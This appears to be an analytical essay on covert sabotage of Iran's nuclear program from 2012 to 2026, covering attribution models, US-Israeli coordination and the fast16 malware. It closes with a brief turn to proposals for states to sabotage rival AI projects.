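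So the United States did have contacts in Jundallah, whatever the memos concluded. This doesn't refute Perry, since an American detective and Israelis posing as Americans could have been talking to the same group. But it would have made it very hard for Iran to find out who was really dealing with Jundallah. A captured militant who told Iranian interrogators he worked for the Americans might have been lying, telling the truth, or fooled by a Mossad officer with a false passport.

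### Reprisals in India, Georgia and Thailand

In February 2012, a month after Roshan's death, magnetic bombs much like the one that killed him targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. In Thailand that month, an Iranian operative threw a grenade at police, but it bounced off a tree and blew off his legs. In July, a bombing in Bulgaria killed five Israeli tourists. Investigators mostly suspected Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group that Iran supports, or the Quds Force, which runs the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad.

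Iran had accused both the United States and Israel of murder, but the February attacks targeted Israelis. Iranian leaders may have thought all along that Israel was responsible, or they may have wanted to hit the less dangerous of the two countries. Either way, their public accusations are a poor guide to how they divided the blame in practice. The American denial may have helped keep Americans from being targeted, but there is no sign that it was necessary.

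The wider campaign also endangered Americans. In 2011 the Obama administration accused Iran of plotting to kill the Saudi ambassador in a Washington restaurant, an attack that could easily have killed other diners.

Ford, too, thought deniability might limit retaliation, and the February attacks partly support his view. Iran retaliated in a way it could deny, rather than firing missiles at Israel. The attackers could also show Israel what the bombs were for without claiming them, because they copied the method used in Tehran.

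India, Georgia and Thailand suffered some of the harm from keeping the conflict deniable. None of them had any known part in the killings, but Israeli diplomats abroad were easier to reach than officials in Israel. Saudi Arabia, where Aramco was attacked in August 2012, was already a rival of Iran, whereas Thailand had only let Israel open an embassy. An ally may avoid some of the danger by staying out of a covert campaign, but a country that happens to host a target doesn't have that choice.

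### How a target decides whom to blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim that is not certain who attacked it. Attribution means working out who carried out an operation, and misattribution means getting it wrong.

In the model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender sees some clues or none, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. She may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Iran missed the Stuxnet attack for its first few years.

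The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* from retaliating against an innocent one. She therefore retaliates when she thinks the probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, she has to be more than 75 percent sure.

Her belief depends on the clues and on how she expects each suspect to behave. With a bomb under a car there is no chance of a false alarm, and the formula reduces to

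*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ).

Here *p* is the probability that a suspect attacks when it has the opportunity, and *c* is the probability that its attack would leave these clues.

In an invented example, A and B are allies. From past behavior, the target thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B was behind an attack, a 30 percent chance that A was, and a 10 percent chance that someone else was. The clues point to A, because half of A's attacks would leave clues like these, compared with only 2 percent of B's and 5 percent of anyone else's. In a second version, the target knows that B sometimes imitates A, so 20 percent of B's attacks would leave these clues.

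| Suspect | Suspicion before the clues | Suspicion after, if B does not imitate A | Suspicion after, if B is known to imitate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 7% | 44% |
| Others | 10% | 3% | 2% |

In the first case, A's figure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total for all three suspects is 0.15 + 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.167, so A's share is about 90 percent. In the second case, B's figure rises from 0.012 to 0.12, which cuts A's share to about 55 percent. A target that requires 75 percent certainty would retaliate against A in the first case and against nobody in the second. A little imitation would be enough to protect A, because A's share falls to 75 percent once the target believes that 7.5 percent of B's attacks would look like A's.

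A is in the most danger when B imitates it and the target doesn't know. The target still puts B's figure at 2 percent, so it is 90 percent sure that A is responsible and retaliates. But A would be innocent in about 45 percent of such cases. If Israel was posing as the CIA, Americans were safer once Iran had read about it in Perry's article, provided that Iran believed him.

Possible attackers affect each other even if none of them imitates another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk in attacking and attack more often. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it retaliates when it sees clues pointing to either country, which deters some attacks. Then Iran improves its detection and catches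 every Israeli attack, but the clues from the attacks it used to miss point to Saudi Arabia.

If both countries kept attacking as often as before, the chance that an apparently Saudi attack was really Saudi would fall to 38 percent. Iran stops retaliating for apparently Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the chance that an apparently Israeli attack is really Israeli also falls, to 62 percent, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Both countries then attack whenever they can. The numbers are made up, but the mechanism suggests that a target that gets better at noticing sabotage can end up suffering more of it.

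The model also predicts that, other things being equal, an imitator will pose as a country that attacks often, is easy to imitate, and launches attacks that the target readily detects and identifies. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Russian military intelligence, which used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. If the same holds between allies, each American operation that Iran discovered would have made the United States a better country for Israel to imitate.

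Unlike the attackers in the model, allies care what happens to one another. A break with Washington would have hurt Israel, which should have made it more careful about using the CIA's name. But if Israeli leaders wanted the United States in a war with Iran, Iranian retaliation against Americans could have served their purpose, and that would be entrapment through misattribution. Nothing in Perry's account suggests that this was the plan. Israel may have used the CIA's name simply because Sunni militants, who would probably have refused to work for Israel, were more willing to work for America.

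The model also assumes that the defender wants to punish only the attacker. Iran might reasonably have held the United States responsible for Israel's actions, because the United States armed and protected Israel. In that case, better attribution would not have helped the United States, since Iran could have blamed it even while knowing exactly who had attached the bomb.

### What a blamed partner can do

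The United States denied involvement in January 2012, which had little immediate downside. But as Ford says, officials issue routine denials whether or not they are true. A denial that innocent and guilty governments would both issue should not change the target's mind. The American denial was perhaps a little more credible because it went beyond the usual wording, but it lost credibility after June, when newspapers described the American role in Stuxnet.

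Because the United States and Israel were the only serious suspects, Washington's denial also pointed to Israel. By condemning the killing, Washington signaled to Israel that it would not share the risks of such operations. Washington may have intended that signal, and it could have made Israel more careful. But Barak already feared abandonment, and a public condemnation can't have reassured him.

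A blamed government could instead punish its ally. According to a summary by JMCC, a Palestinian news service, Perry reported that Obama later downgraded joint programs with Israel. But Obama also continued Stuxnet, which depended on Israeli help. Cutting Israel off from joint covert work would have removed a reason for it not to bomb Iran and left Washington knowing less about Israel's plans. Perry told +972 Magazine that if the Pollard case had not ended the relationship, this would not either. Israeli officials could make the same judgment, and a threat they did not believe would hardly have restrained them.

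Finally, the blamed government can say nothing and accept the blame. This avoids a public quarrel and leaves the target unsure who was responsible, which might suit a government that wants the target to fear it. But the ally then benefits from the operation while its partner suffers some of the consequences, so the ally has less reason to ask before the next one. The people most exposed to retaliation would have been American soldiers, diplomats and travelers within Iran's reach, who had no way of knowing what someone had done in their country's name.

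## Sabotage during nuclear talks and the turn to open war, 2020–2026

After January 2012 the killings of Iranian scientists stopped for almost nine years, and diplomacy replaced sabotage as the main check on Iran's nuclear program. The JCPOA of 2015 limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, to what level and with which centrifuges. American negotiators designed the limits to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, at about a year. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* (Brewer) dates Iran's first violations to mid-2019, and by January 2020 Iran had stopped recognizing most of the limits on enrichment. When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the estimated breakout time was two or three months.

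Israel had resumed covert operations before Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal. In January 2018, according to the United States Institute of Peace, a Mossad team cut through 32 safes in a Tehran warehouse and took about 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive. Netanyahu presented the material publicly on April 30, about a week before Trump left the deal, as proof that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. Trump already disliked the deal, so the operation did not cause conflict between the two allies. Some later operations took place under President Biden, who wanted to restore the deal.

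### A factory and a scientist

On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked the building at Natanz where Iran assembled its advanced centrifuges, the IR-4 and IR-6. They enrich uranium much faster than the IR-1, the older model that Stuxnet attacked. The Institute for Science and International Security judged from satellite images that the damage to the main hall was probably beyond repair. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization conceded that the explosion might slow work on the new machines, and USIP estimates that it set the work back by months. American newspapers reported that Israel had planted a bomb.

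Iran eventually began digging tunnels at Natanz. *Iran Building New Underground Nuclear Facility in Response to Israeli Attacks*, which summarizes a New York Times report, describes a vast network that only the largest American bunker-busting bomb, which Israel did not have, could reach. American officials were not especially alarmed, because the work would take years. But sabotage above ground had given Iran a reason to move its program beyond the reach of Israeli bombs, which was what Ehud Barak had feared in 2011.

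On November 27, 2020, attackers shot and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road about 40 miles east of Tehran. He had led the weapons program that Iran halted in 2003, and many of its staff continued to work under him afterwards. Iran blamed Israel. In December the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, far above the JCPOA's limit of 3.67 percent, and to produce uranium metal, the form used in a bomb's core. Iran began producing small quantities of the metal in February 2021.

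Brewer thinks Fakhrizadeh's death mattered more than many experts expected. They thought it would make little difference because he had probably passed on what he knew. But a weapons program also needs a skilled manager and someone who can argue for it at the top of the government, and Fakhrizadeh may have been both. The theft of the archive and the killings also showed Iran's leaders that foreign spies had penetrated the group he ran, so they might hesitate to give it a secret bomb project. Brewer admits that outsiders know little about Fakhrizadeh's real role, and that his death would have mattered much less if he was a figurehead.

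If Brewer is right, the killing slowed work on the weapon, while the law that followed sped up production of the material for it. A senior Israeli intelligence official said in 2021 that enrichment had advanced but the weapons project had made no progress. The official's statement is weak evidence that the killing worked, because American intelligence believed Iran had not been doing the most important weapons work before it.

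### The blackout at Natanz

Talks on restoring the JCPOA began in Vienna on April 6, 2021. The United States and Iran did not meet directly, and the other parties carried messages between them. On April 10 President Hassan Rouhani inspected new centrifuges in Tehran. Early the next morning an explosion cut the power at Natanz, damaging thousands of centrifuges. A senior member of parliament said someone had smuggled in 300 pounds of explosives inside equipment Iran had sent abroad for repair. The New York Times reported that full repairs could take nine months.

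At a briefing on April 12, press secretary Jen Psaki said the United States "was not involved in any manner" (The White House, 2021). A reporter had also asked whether the administration had tried to tell Tehran this through intermediaries, but Psaki did not answer that part. She said she expected the talks to resume that Wednesday.

Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, promised revenge on Israel but said Iran would not fall into a trap by letting the sabotage affect the talks. In a letter to the United Nations, which USIP reprints, he listed Israel's record of sabotage but said Iran was withholding final judgment on the culprit until it had investigated. This left Iran free to keep negotiating with the United States, Israel's closest ally. But on April 13, deputy foreign minister Abbas Araghchi, who led Iran's team in Vienna, announced that Iran would install 1,000 more centrifuges at Natanz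 and enrich uranium to 60 percent, the highest level it had ever acknowledged.

In his letter, Zarif also threatened "any power with knowledge of, or acquiescence in, this act," calling any such power an accomplice to a war crime.

### Two hours' notice

That August, American and Israeli officials told The New York Times that Israel had given the United States less than two hours' notice of the operation, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu scaled back intelligence-sharing when Biden took office*. Senior American officials complained that Israel had broken a long-standing unwritten agreement to tell Washington about covert operations early enough for it to object.

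Middle East Eye's *Israel gave US two-hour notice before attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility* reports that CIA director William Burns telephoned Mossad head Yossi Cohen after the attack. Cohen blamed operational constraints for the short notice and said Israel had not been sure until the last minute that it would go ahead. According to The Jewish Press (2021), Burns did not believe him. Cohen may have been telling the truth about the final decision, but if the explosives did arrive in repaired equipment, somebody had been preparing the attack for much longer, and Israel could have told the United States about those preparations.

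Officials offered a simpler explanation, that Netanyahu's government withheld information from the Biden administration so that the administration could not restrict Israel's operations. Some Israelis said they feared American leaks, a fear that American officials called unfounded. A former Obama administration official also acknowledged that Washington had once kept its talks with Iran secret from Israel, which found out independently. Netanyahu therefore had some reason to think Washington might again make a deal without him.

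The short notice made the United States an accomplice by Zarif's standard, but it came too late for anyone to assess the plan or ask Israel to call it off. Psaki's denial would have been more convincing if Washington had known nothing. It may have been literally true, since knowing about an attack is not the same as taking part, but Iranian officials who read in August about the two hours' notice had grounds to feel misled.

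The administration also had little leverage over Israel. Iran had broken up much of the American spy network in Iran, so the United States increasingly relied on Israeli intelligence about the program it was negotiating over. Two weeks after the explosion, Cohen visited Washington to repair relations and got a warm reception.

### Karaj and the lost cameras

In June 2021, about ten days after Naftali Bennett replaced Netanyahu as prime minister, an attack hit a factory at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. This time Israel consulted the United States beforehand, and it did so again before striking an Iranian missile base in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel consulted with US ahead of Iran strikes*. The White House praised Bennett's government for being more open than Netanyahu's, according to Avatoday's *Israel consulted with US before targeting Iran's nuke sites* (2021).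 The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu* reported that Netanyahu, by then opposition leader, called such consultation a grave mistake.

Consultation gave Washington the chance to object before the attack, but also fuller knowledge of it, which made the attack harder to disown. It is unclear from the press accounts whether American officials objected to the Karaj operation. If they did, Israel went ahead anyway, and if they did not, they had accepted the kind of attack that they were soon telling Israel to stop.

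The explosion destroyed much of the factory's stock of parts, along with the cameras and sensors that the International Atomic Energy Agency used to monitor production. By late summer the factory was making parts again. By November, Iran still had not let inspectors replace their equipment, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, flew to Tehran to ask for access. An Iranian spokesman said that Israeli sabotage, and other countries' silence about it, had affected "some technical aspects" of Iran's dealings with the agency.

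The attack probably did Israel more harm than good. It set back Iran's production by a few months, but inspectors lost track of how many centrifuge parts Iran was making. Analysts need to know how many centrifuges Iran has to estimate its breakout time. After months of unrecorded production, they can no longer rule out a small secret plant, and an Israeli government inclined to assume the worst would have more reason to strike.

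In November 2021, with talks about to resume, American officials told Israeli officials that the repeated attacks might be satisfying but were counterproductive, because they encouraged Iran to rebuild faster and with better machines. They added that a repeat of Stuxnet was no longer realistic, since Iran had improved its defenses. The Jerusalem Post's *Biden pressuring Israel not to undermine nuclear negotiations* reports that Israel refused to stop.

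### Cause or pretext

Iran's leaders said openly that they were enriching uranium to 60 percent because of the attack. Rouhani called it "an answer to your evilness," according to Associated Press' *Iran president calls 60% enrichment an answer to 'evilness'* (2021). But he also seemed to see it as a bargaining chip, saying in the same remarks that Israel had wanted Iran to go into the talks with empty hands and that Iran's hands were now full. In his letter, Zarif also promised that Iran would reverse its nuclear steps once the United States lifted its sanctions, which suggests that Iran's dispute with Washington still mattered more than the explosion.

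Iran announced the new enrichment level two days after the blackout and was producing the material that month, using a group of IR-6 centrifuges in a separate pilot plant above ground. It therefore already had the machines and knew how to run them. The sabotage cannot have given Iran that ability, though it may have given Iran a reason to use it.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, usually put at 90 percent, is done at low levels of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 140 heavier atoms for every atom of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. At 20 percent enrichment there are four, and at 60 percent fewer than one. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 20 percent has already had about nine tenths of the processing needed to reach weapons grade. The parliamentary law of December 2020, which required enrichment to 20 percent, had therefore taken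 Iran most of the way. Going to 60 percent still mattered because it cut the remaining work by roughly three quarters and produced material that could be used in a crude bomb without further enrichment.

Iran had been breaking the JCPOA's limits since 2019, mainly because Trump had left the deal and restored sanctions, so sabotage did not start the escalation. But Rouhani's government wanted sanctions relief and had good reasons not to alarm the other negotiators in the second week of talks. Without the explosion at Natanz, it is hard to see why it would have chosen that week to start enriching uranium to 60 percent. The attack probably determined the timing, and perhaps the level, of a step that Iran might otherwise have saved for a breakdown in the talks.

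Iran's tunnels and its replacement of broken IR-1 centrifuges with better machines were more clearly a result of sabotage than its enrichment to 60 percent was. Moving underground helped protect Natanz from the next bomb, which enriching to 60 percent did not.

### The case for the attacks

Israel had a reasonable argument for sabotaging the program during the talks. Even if fully restored, the JCPOA would have kept Iran a year from a bomb only until about 2026, and it would have left Iran with an enrichment industry. Bennett's government opposed the deal, as Netanyahu's had. If Israeli leaders expected the talks to produce a temporary limit or nothing, destroying centrifuges must have looked like the only certain gain.

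The blackout also did real damage. In mid-November 2021, seven months later, inspectors found that 28 of the 31 groups of IR-1 centrifuges installed in the underground plant were running, along with all eight groups of more advanced machines. If the plant had stopped completely and then recovered steadily over those seven months, Iran would have lost about three and a half months of output. The actual loss was probably smaller, unless some centrifuges ran badly after they restarted.

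Officials and experts disagree about whether the attacks left Iran further from a bomb. Biden administration officials and some at the International Atomic Energy Agency said Iran was further ahead than it would have been without them, while some Israeli intelligence officials and nuclear experts said they had slowed it down. Both views depend on a guess about what Iran would have done if left alone. The American view seems better supported for enrichment, since Iran ended 2021 with newer machines and more highly enriched uranium. The Israeli view is stronger for advanced centrifuges, because Iran might have built many more of them if it had kept its assembly hall.

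Brewer makes a different argument for sabotage, that it could have helped American diplomacy. Washington wanted to restore the one-year breakout time, and the main obstacle was the experience Iran was gaining with advanced centrifuges, which no agreement could take away. By keeping Iranian engineers from mastering those machines, sabotage would have kept the deal worth having. He thought this benefit might well be worth the risk of escalation. But that risk included Iran producing 60 percent uranium, one of the two activities he said gave it lasting knowledge, and such knowledge was the harm he wanted sabotage to prevent.

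The April attack did not stop the talks, and a senior American official later said that the text of an agreement was largely complete by June. Iran then stalled until its presidential election. The hard-liner Ebrahim Raisi won, and his government wanted different terms. The election did more harm to the talks than the explosion did. If the sabotage hurt them, it did so slowly, by prompting Iran to gain knowledge that made the old deal less valuable to Washington.

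### Spies, drones and the war of June 2025

By October 2023 Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iranian strategy up to 2025, Iran's leaders at first thought this capability protected them, and some officials threatened for the first time to build a weapon if an enemy crossed certain lines. In 2024, as Iran's conventional forces and allied militias lost strength, those leaders increasingly saw the program as a weakness that might invite an attack, and the study concludes that it did invite one.

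American pressure still kept Israel from striking Iran's nuclear sites that autumn. Biden said publicly that he would not support such strikes, and on October 26 Israeli aircraft hit air defenses and missile factories instead (Davenport 2024, *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*). Withholding support, the method Snyder describes, worked here without sabotage as an added inducement, though the raid also left Iran less able to defend its nuclear sites against a later attack.

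In spring 2025, while the Trump administration was holding its own talks with Iran, American officials worried that Israel might attack with little warning. Both sides were considering an interim declaration partly to prevent an attack, according to The Times of Israel's *US officials concerned Israel may strike Iran nuke sites without much warning*. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the sixth round of talks was due. Israeli agents reportedly opened the assault from inside Iran with drones they had hidden there, while aircraft bombed nuclear sites and killed military leaders and scientists.

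The operation drew on years of spying. The Washington Examiner's *Israel’s urgency to attack Iran came after years of covert intelligence operations* reports that spies on the ground had mapped Natanz, noting which buildings above and below ground held piping and other equipment. The article dates Israel's preparations to at least 2010. That year, Israel was still a partner in Stuxnet, which American officials hoped would persuade Israel not to attack. Israel seems to have pursued sabotage and plans for an air strike at the same time.

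Nine days later American bombers struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. There is evidence that Washington was more willing to fight than it looked, which complicates The Strategist's view that Israel had dragged the United States into the war. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal. Egypt Independent reports that two American congressmen urged Israeli leaders in May to let the deadline run out, and that Israel attacked on day 61. Middle East Eye reported that Israel had shown the administration its plans beforehand and that the two governments had planted stories about a rift to mislead Iran.

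US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, helped the bombers by disabling Iranian air defenses. This stayed secret until February 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران*, an Arabic-language account of the operation. Cyber Command had found a weak point in a closed and very complex military network. It is unlikely to have done that in the nine days between Israel's first strikes and the American ones, so the United States had probably been preparing to join an attack before Israel launched one. This suggests that Israel had more influence over when the United States attacked than over whether it did. It does not rule out entrapment, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never choose to fight.

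In 2021 Israel sabotaged a plant while the United States was negotiating with Iran, and the United States complained. If the story about planted leaks is true, the 2025 negotiations may have served as cover for the attack, and Iranian officials would have had reason to doubt any later American claim that Israel was acting alone.

### Cyber operations in the open, 2026

The next war began on February 28, 2026, with an Israeli strike that killed Ayatollah Khamenei and other senior officials. Years earlier, Israeli intelligence had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and sent encrypted footage to servers in Israel. CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a camera near Khamenei's compound that showed where bodyguards and drivers parked and whom they escorted. On the morning of the strike,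 Israel used the cameras and hacked mobile phone networks to confirm that he was meeting senior officials as planned, and this determined when the war began, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

Two days later General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers." The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* quotes him describing attacks on Iranian communications that prepared the way for the bombing. This openness was a change from the silence of June 2025. Trump had set a precedent in January, when he credited American "expertise" with a blackout in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president.

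The United States had claimed the cyber operations, so they were no longer covert, but the methods remained secret. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Caine did not describe what Cyber Command had done, and former officials told the publication that they expected some capabilities to be held back for later. The US government lost little by claiming the operations, because a government that is openly bombing a country does not need to deny that it also jammed its radios. In June 2025 it had kept the cyber operation secret even after announcing the air raid, presumably to protect a way into Iranian systems that it might want to use again.

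Public boasting also makes it harder to tell what worked. Internet traffic in Iran fell to 4 percent of its normal level as the attack began, and hackers took official news agencies offline. But the Iranian government has shut down the Internet in past crises, so the United States and Israel may not have caused most of the drop.

### Delay and preparation

Sabotage may have been one reason Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites between July 2020 and June 2025, because it gave successive Israeli governments a way to act against the program without American bombs or a regional war. But American opposition and Iran's ability to retaliate, with missiles and through Hezbollah, would have discouraged an attack anyway. These explanations fit the timing better than sabotage does, since Israel went to war when Iran's defenses were weak and Washington had stopped objecting. In late 2021, while the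 covert attacks continued, Bennett also approved more money for planning and practicing air strikes.

There is better evidence that the covert campaign helped Israel prepare for the wars. Agents who can put a bomb in an enrichment plant can also report on its layout, and a network that smuggles in explosives can also smuggle in drones. Israel needed recruits, safe routes into Iran and detailed knowledge of Iranian security for both the sabotage and the wartime operations, though the reports do not show that the same people carried out both.

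Sabotage also changed Iran's program in ways that made an attack more tempting. Enriching uranium to 60 percent shortened the warning Israel could expect. The missing cameras made estimates less reliable, and the tunnels could put centrifuges out of reach. Iran chose each of these steps and had alternatives, and it had already greatly expanded its program in response to American sanctions. Still, an Israeli official in 2025 would have seen a greater danger, and Israel's own operations had helped create some of it.

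The months before the 2026 war cast doubt on the idea that sabotage can persuade an ally to hold off by setting the rival's program back far enough. The June 2025 bombing had done much more damage than any sabotage, and in early February 2026 Western and Israeli officials saw few signs of Iranian progress toward rebuilding enrichment or making a warhead (Granados and Breeden 2026). Three weeks later Israel and the United States attacked anyway. Iran had largely rebuilt its ballistic missile program, and Israel wanted to bring down the regime, so delaying the nuclear work no longer addressed Israel's concerns.

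### Protecting the other side's negotiators

Talks resumed after a ceasefire in April 2026. Araghchi, now foreign minister, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, represented Iran. American officials feared that Israel might kill them. Israeli air strikes had already killed two other Iranians involved in contacts with Washington, Ali Larijani and Kamal Kharazi. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the administration had asked Israel to spare at least Ghalibaf. Some officials said it had also asked other countries in the region to warn Iran.

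One of the officials' concerns was the assassination of the two negotiators. During the war, this would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary targeting, because both men held senior posts in an enemy government. After April, the United States was trying to protect them from its own ally, because an assassination would have ended the talks and restarted the fighting, with American forces in the middle of it.

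Iran also asked Washington, through Pakistan and Qatar, to guarantee that Israel would carry out no covert operation against the Iranian delegation. Iranian officials evidently thought that Washington either controlled Israel or should answer for its actions, but the American warnings suggest that officials in Washington doubted they could control Israel.

Pakistani fighter jets escorted the delegation's planes between the Iranian border and Islamabad in both directions. On the way home, Iranian security officials told those aboard Ghalibaf's plane that two Israeli jets had entered Iranian airspace and planned to attack it. The plane made an emergency landing in Mashhad, and the negotiators traveled about eight hours by land to Tehran. Only Iranian officials have described this threat, and the Israeli embassy in Washington declined to comment. Both men met the Americans again in Switzerland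 in June. Outsiders cannot know whether the warnings saved them or Israel had never meant to kill them during the talks.

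## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, and the fast16 precedent

In April 2026, as the United States and Iran returned to negotiations, the American security company SentinelOne published an analysis of fast16, sabotage software from about 2005 that falsified calculations. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, fast16 was built to put small, systematic errors into engineering simulations, so that engineers would get wrong results from programs they trusted.

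Developers also make AI models by calculation, in training runs that can occupy computers for months. Some strategists expect states to secretly sabotage a rival's training runs. The best-known proposal of this kind cites Stuxnet, but fast16 is a closer precedent because it corrupted results without damaging the machines.

The name fast16 first became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the NSA, one of which mentioned it. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that somebody uploaded a copy of the malware that October to VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but could not work out what it did. *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, by Fountain and Beras, describes how his colleague Vitaly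 Kamluk spent about two weeks analyzing it in early 2026, with AI models checking his work.

Once on a computer, fast16 altered the instructions of certain simulation programs as Windows loaded them. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the simulation on another one would get the same wrong answer.

SentinelOne suspected that the malware targeted three programs, one of them used to model water systems, and warned that the false results could contribute to catastrophic damage. Kamluk told Fountain and Beras he was terrified that someone might be corrupting the work of civil engineers. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified a much narrower target. It confirmed that the malware attacked LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which can simulate car crashes as well as explosions, but interfered mainly in simulations of high-explosive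 detonations. The main alterations also required the simulated material to reach a density that uranium reaches only when a nuclear weapon compresses it.

An infected computer at a carmaker would therefore probably still have produced correct results in crash simulations. Symantec also found that fast16 was designed to stay inside the network it had infected, whereas Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers. If the surviving copy is typical, fast16's designers did far more than Stuxnet's to avoid infecting computers outside the target network.

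### Who made it, and against whom

The leaked NSA tool helped the agency's hackers check whether someone else had already broken into a computer they were in. It displayed "nothing to see here, carry on" for fast16, while for other malware on its list it might display advice to pull back.

An operator who finds an enemy's malware would normally want to report it or leave before being noticed. Telling him to carry on makes most sense if the NSA recognized fast16 as friendly, which would fit a program made by the United States, Israel or another ally. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges it almost certainly the work of a state and probably American. Its makers understood nuclear weapon physics and the internal workings of two specialized programs, which supports the same conclusion.

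The CIA and the NSA declined to comment, and the Israeli military did not reply, according to *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026). Such silence is routine for intelligence agencies, so it is weak evidence either way.

If an ally made fast16, the NSA knew enough about it to keep its own staff from disturbing it. The ally may have told the NSA, which would be closer coordination than in 2021, when Israel gave Washington less than two hours' notice of the blackout at Natanz. Or the NSA may have discovered the malware itself and guessed whose it was.

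The case that Iran was the target is good but incomplete. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain of it, yet the expert it quotes, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He considers Iran the likely target because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Iranian researchers were also using both programs at the time. Guerrero-Saade says he has never heard of anything except Iran's nuclear program being the target of this kind of cyber sabotage in that period. His argument is less convincing, because fast16 stayed hidden for two decades and other operations may still be hidden.

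A timestamp dates the completion of the surviving version to August 30, 2005, though programmers can falsify such dates. Earlier that month, talks between Iran and the European Union had stalled, and Iran had announced that it would resume the nuclear work it had suspended. Zero Day notes that the developers had started well before then. If Iran was the target, somebody was preparing to sabotage its program while it was negotiating, as Israel did in 2021.

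If the United States made fast16, the 2005 date means it probably had reasons for sabotage other than restraining Israel. Israel had not yet made its reported request for American approval of an air strike, and Sanger traces Olympic Games back only to 2006. Fast16 and Stuxnet may have been parts of the same campaign. Schneier places fast16 years before Stuxnet, but Zero Day reports that Stuxnet was also under development in 2005 and that its operators registered internet domains for it that November.

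### No proof of delay

Nobody has shown that fast16 delayed a weapon. Symantec thinks it would likely have done so, and Albright says it could have been very disruptive, wasting time and money and lowering morale. Both infer this from the code. The engineers who ran the simulations have not given their account, and it is unclear whether they ever found the malware.

The code contains some hints about how the engineers reacted. It had separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have noticed strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then adapted fast16 to it. If so, the attackers would have had a continuing source of information about the engineers' work. They kept updating fast16, which suggests they thought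 the operation was worth continuing, but they could have been wrong.

It is also unclear what the engineers saw. Zero Day reports that the false figures would have made a sound weapon design look like a failure. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or results that made no sense. In one of Symantec's tests, the altered software overstated how much the material would compress. Unlike a false failure, a false success would not have delayed the engineers, and they would have discovered the problem only in a real test, if they ever held one.

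Iran's weapon designers already had design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge before 2003, according to Iranian documents that Israel obtained in 2018. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed Iran had revived it in 2005. Albright thinks research continued on a much smaller scale, using simulations without real explosive tests. If he is right, false results would have been more damaging because the engineers had no experiments to check them against.

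Even so, a six-month delay in designing the weapon would not have delayed a bomb if the designers still finished before Iran had enough enriched uranium. In August 2005 Iran was only preparing to enrich uranium at Natanz for the first time, and it was years away from having enough for a weapon.

The model by Vićić and her coauthors leaves out physical damage, so it fits fast16 better than Stuxnet. Fast16 could have made a sound design appear to fail in simulation. But unlike damage to centrifuges, most of the damage from this kind of sabotage can be undone once engineers discover it, because they can rerun their old simulations on clean computers.

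### The covert step in AI deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage the AI projects of any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The three authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

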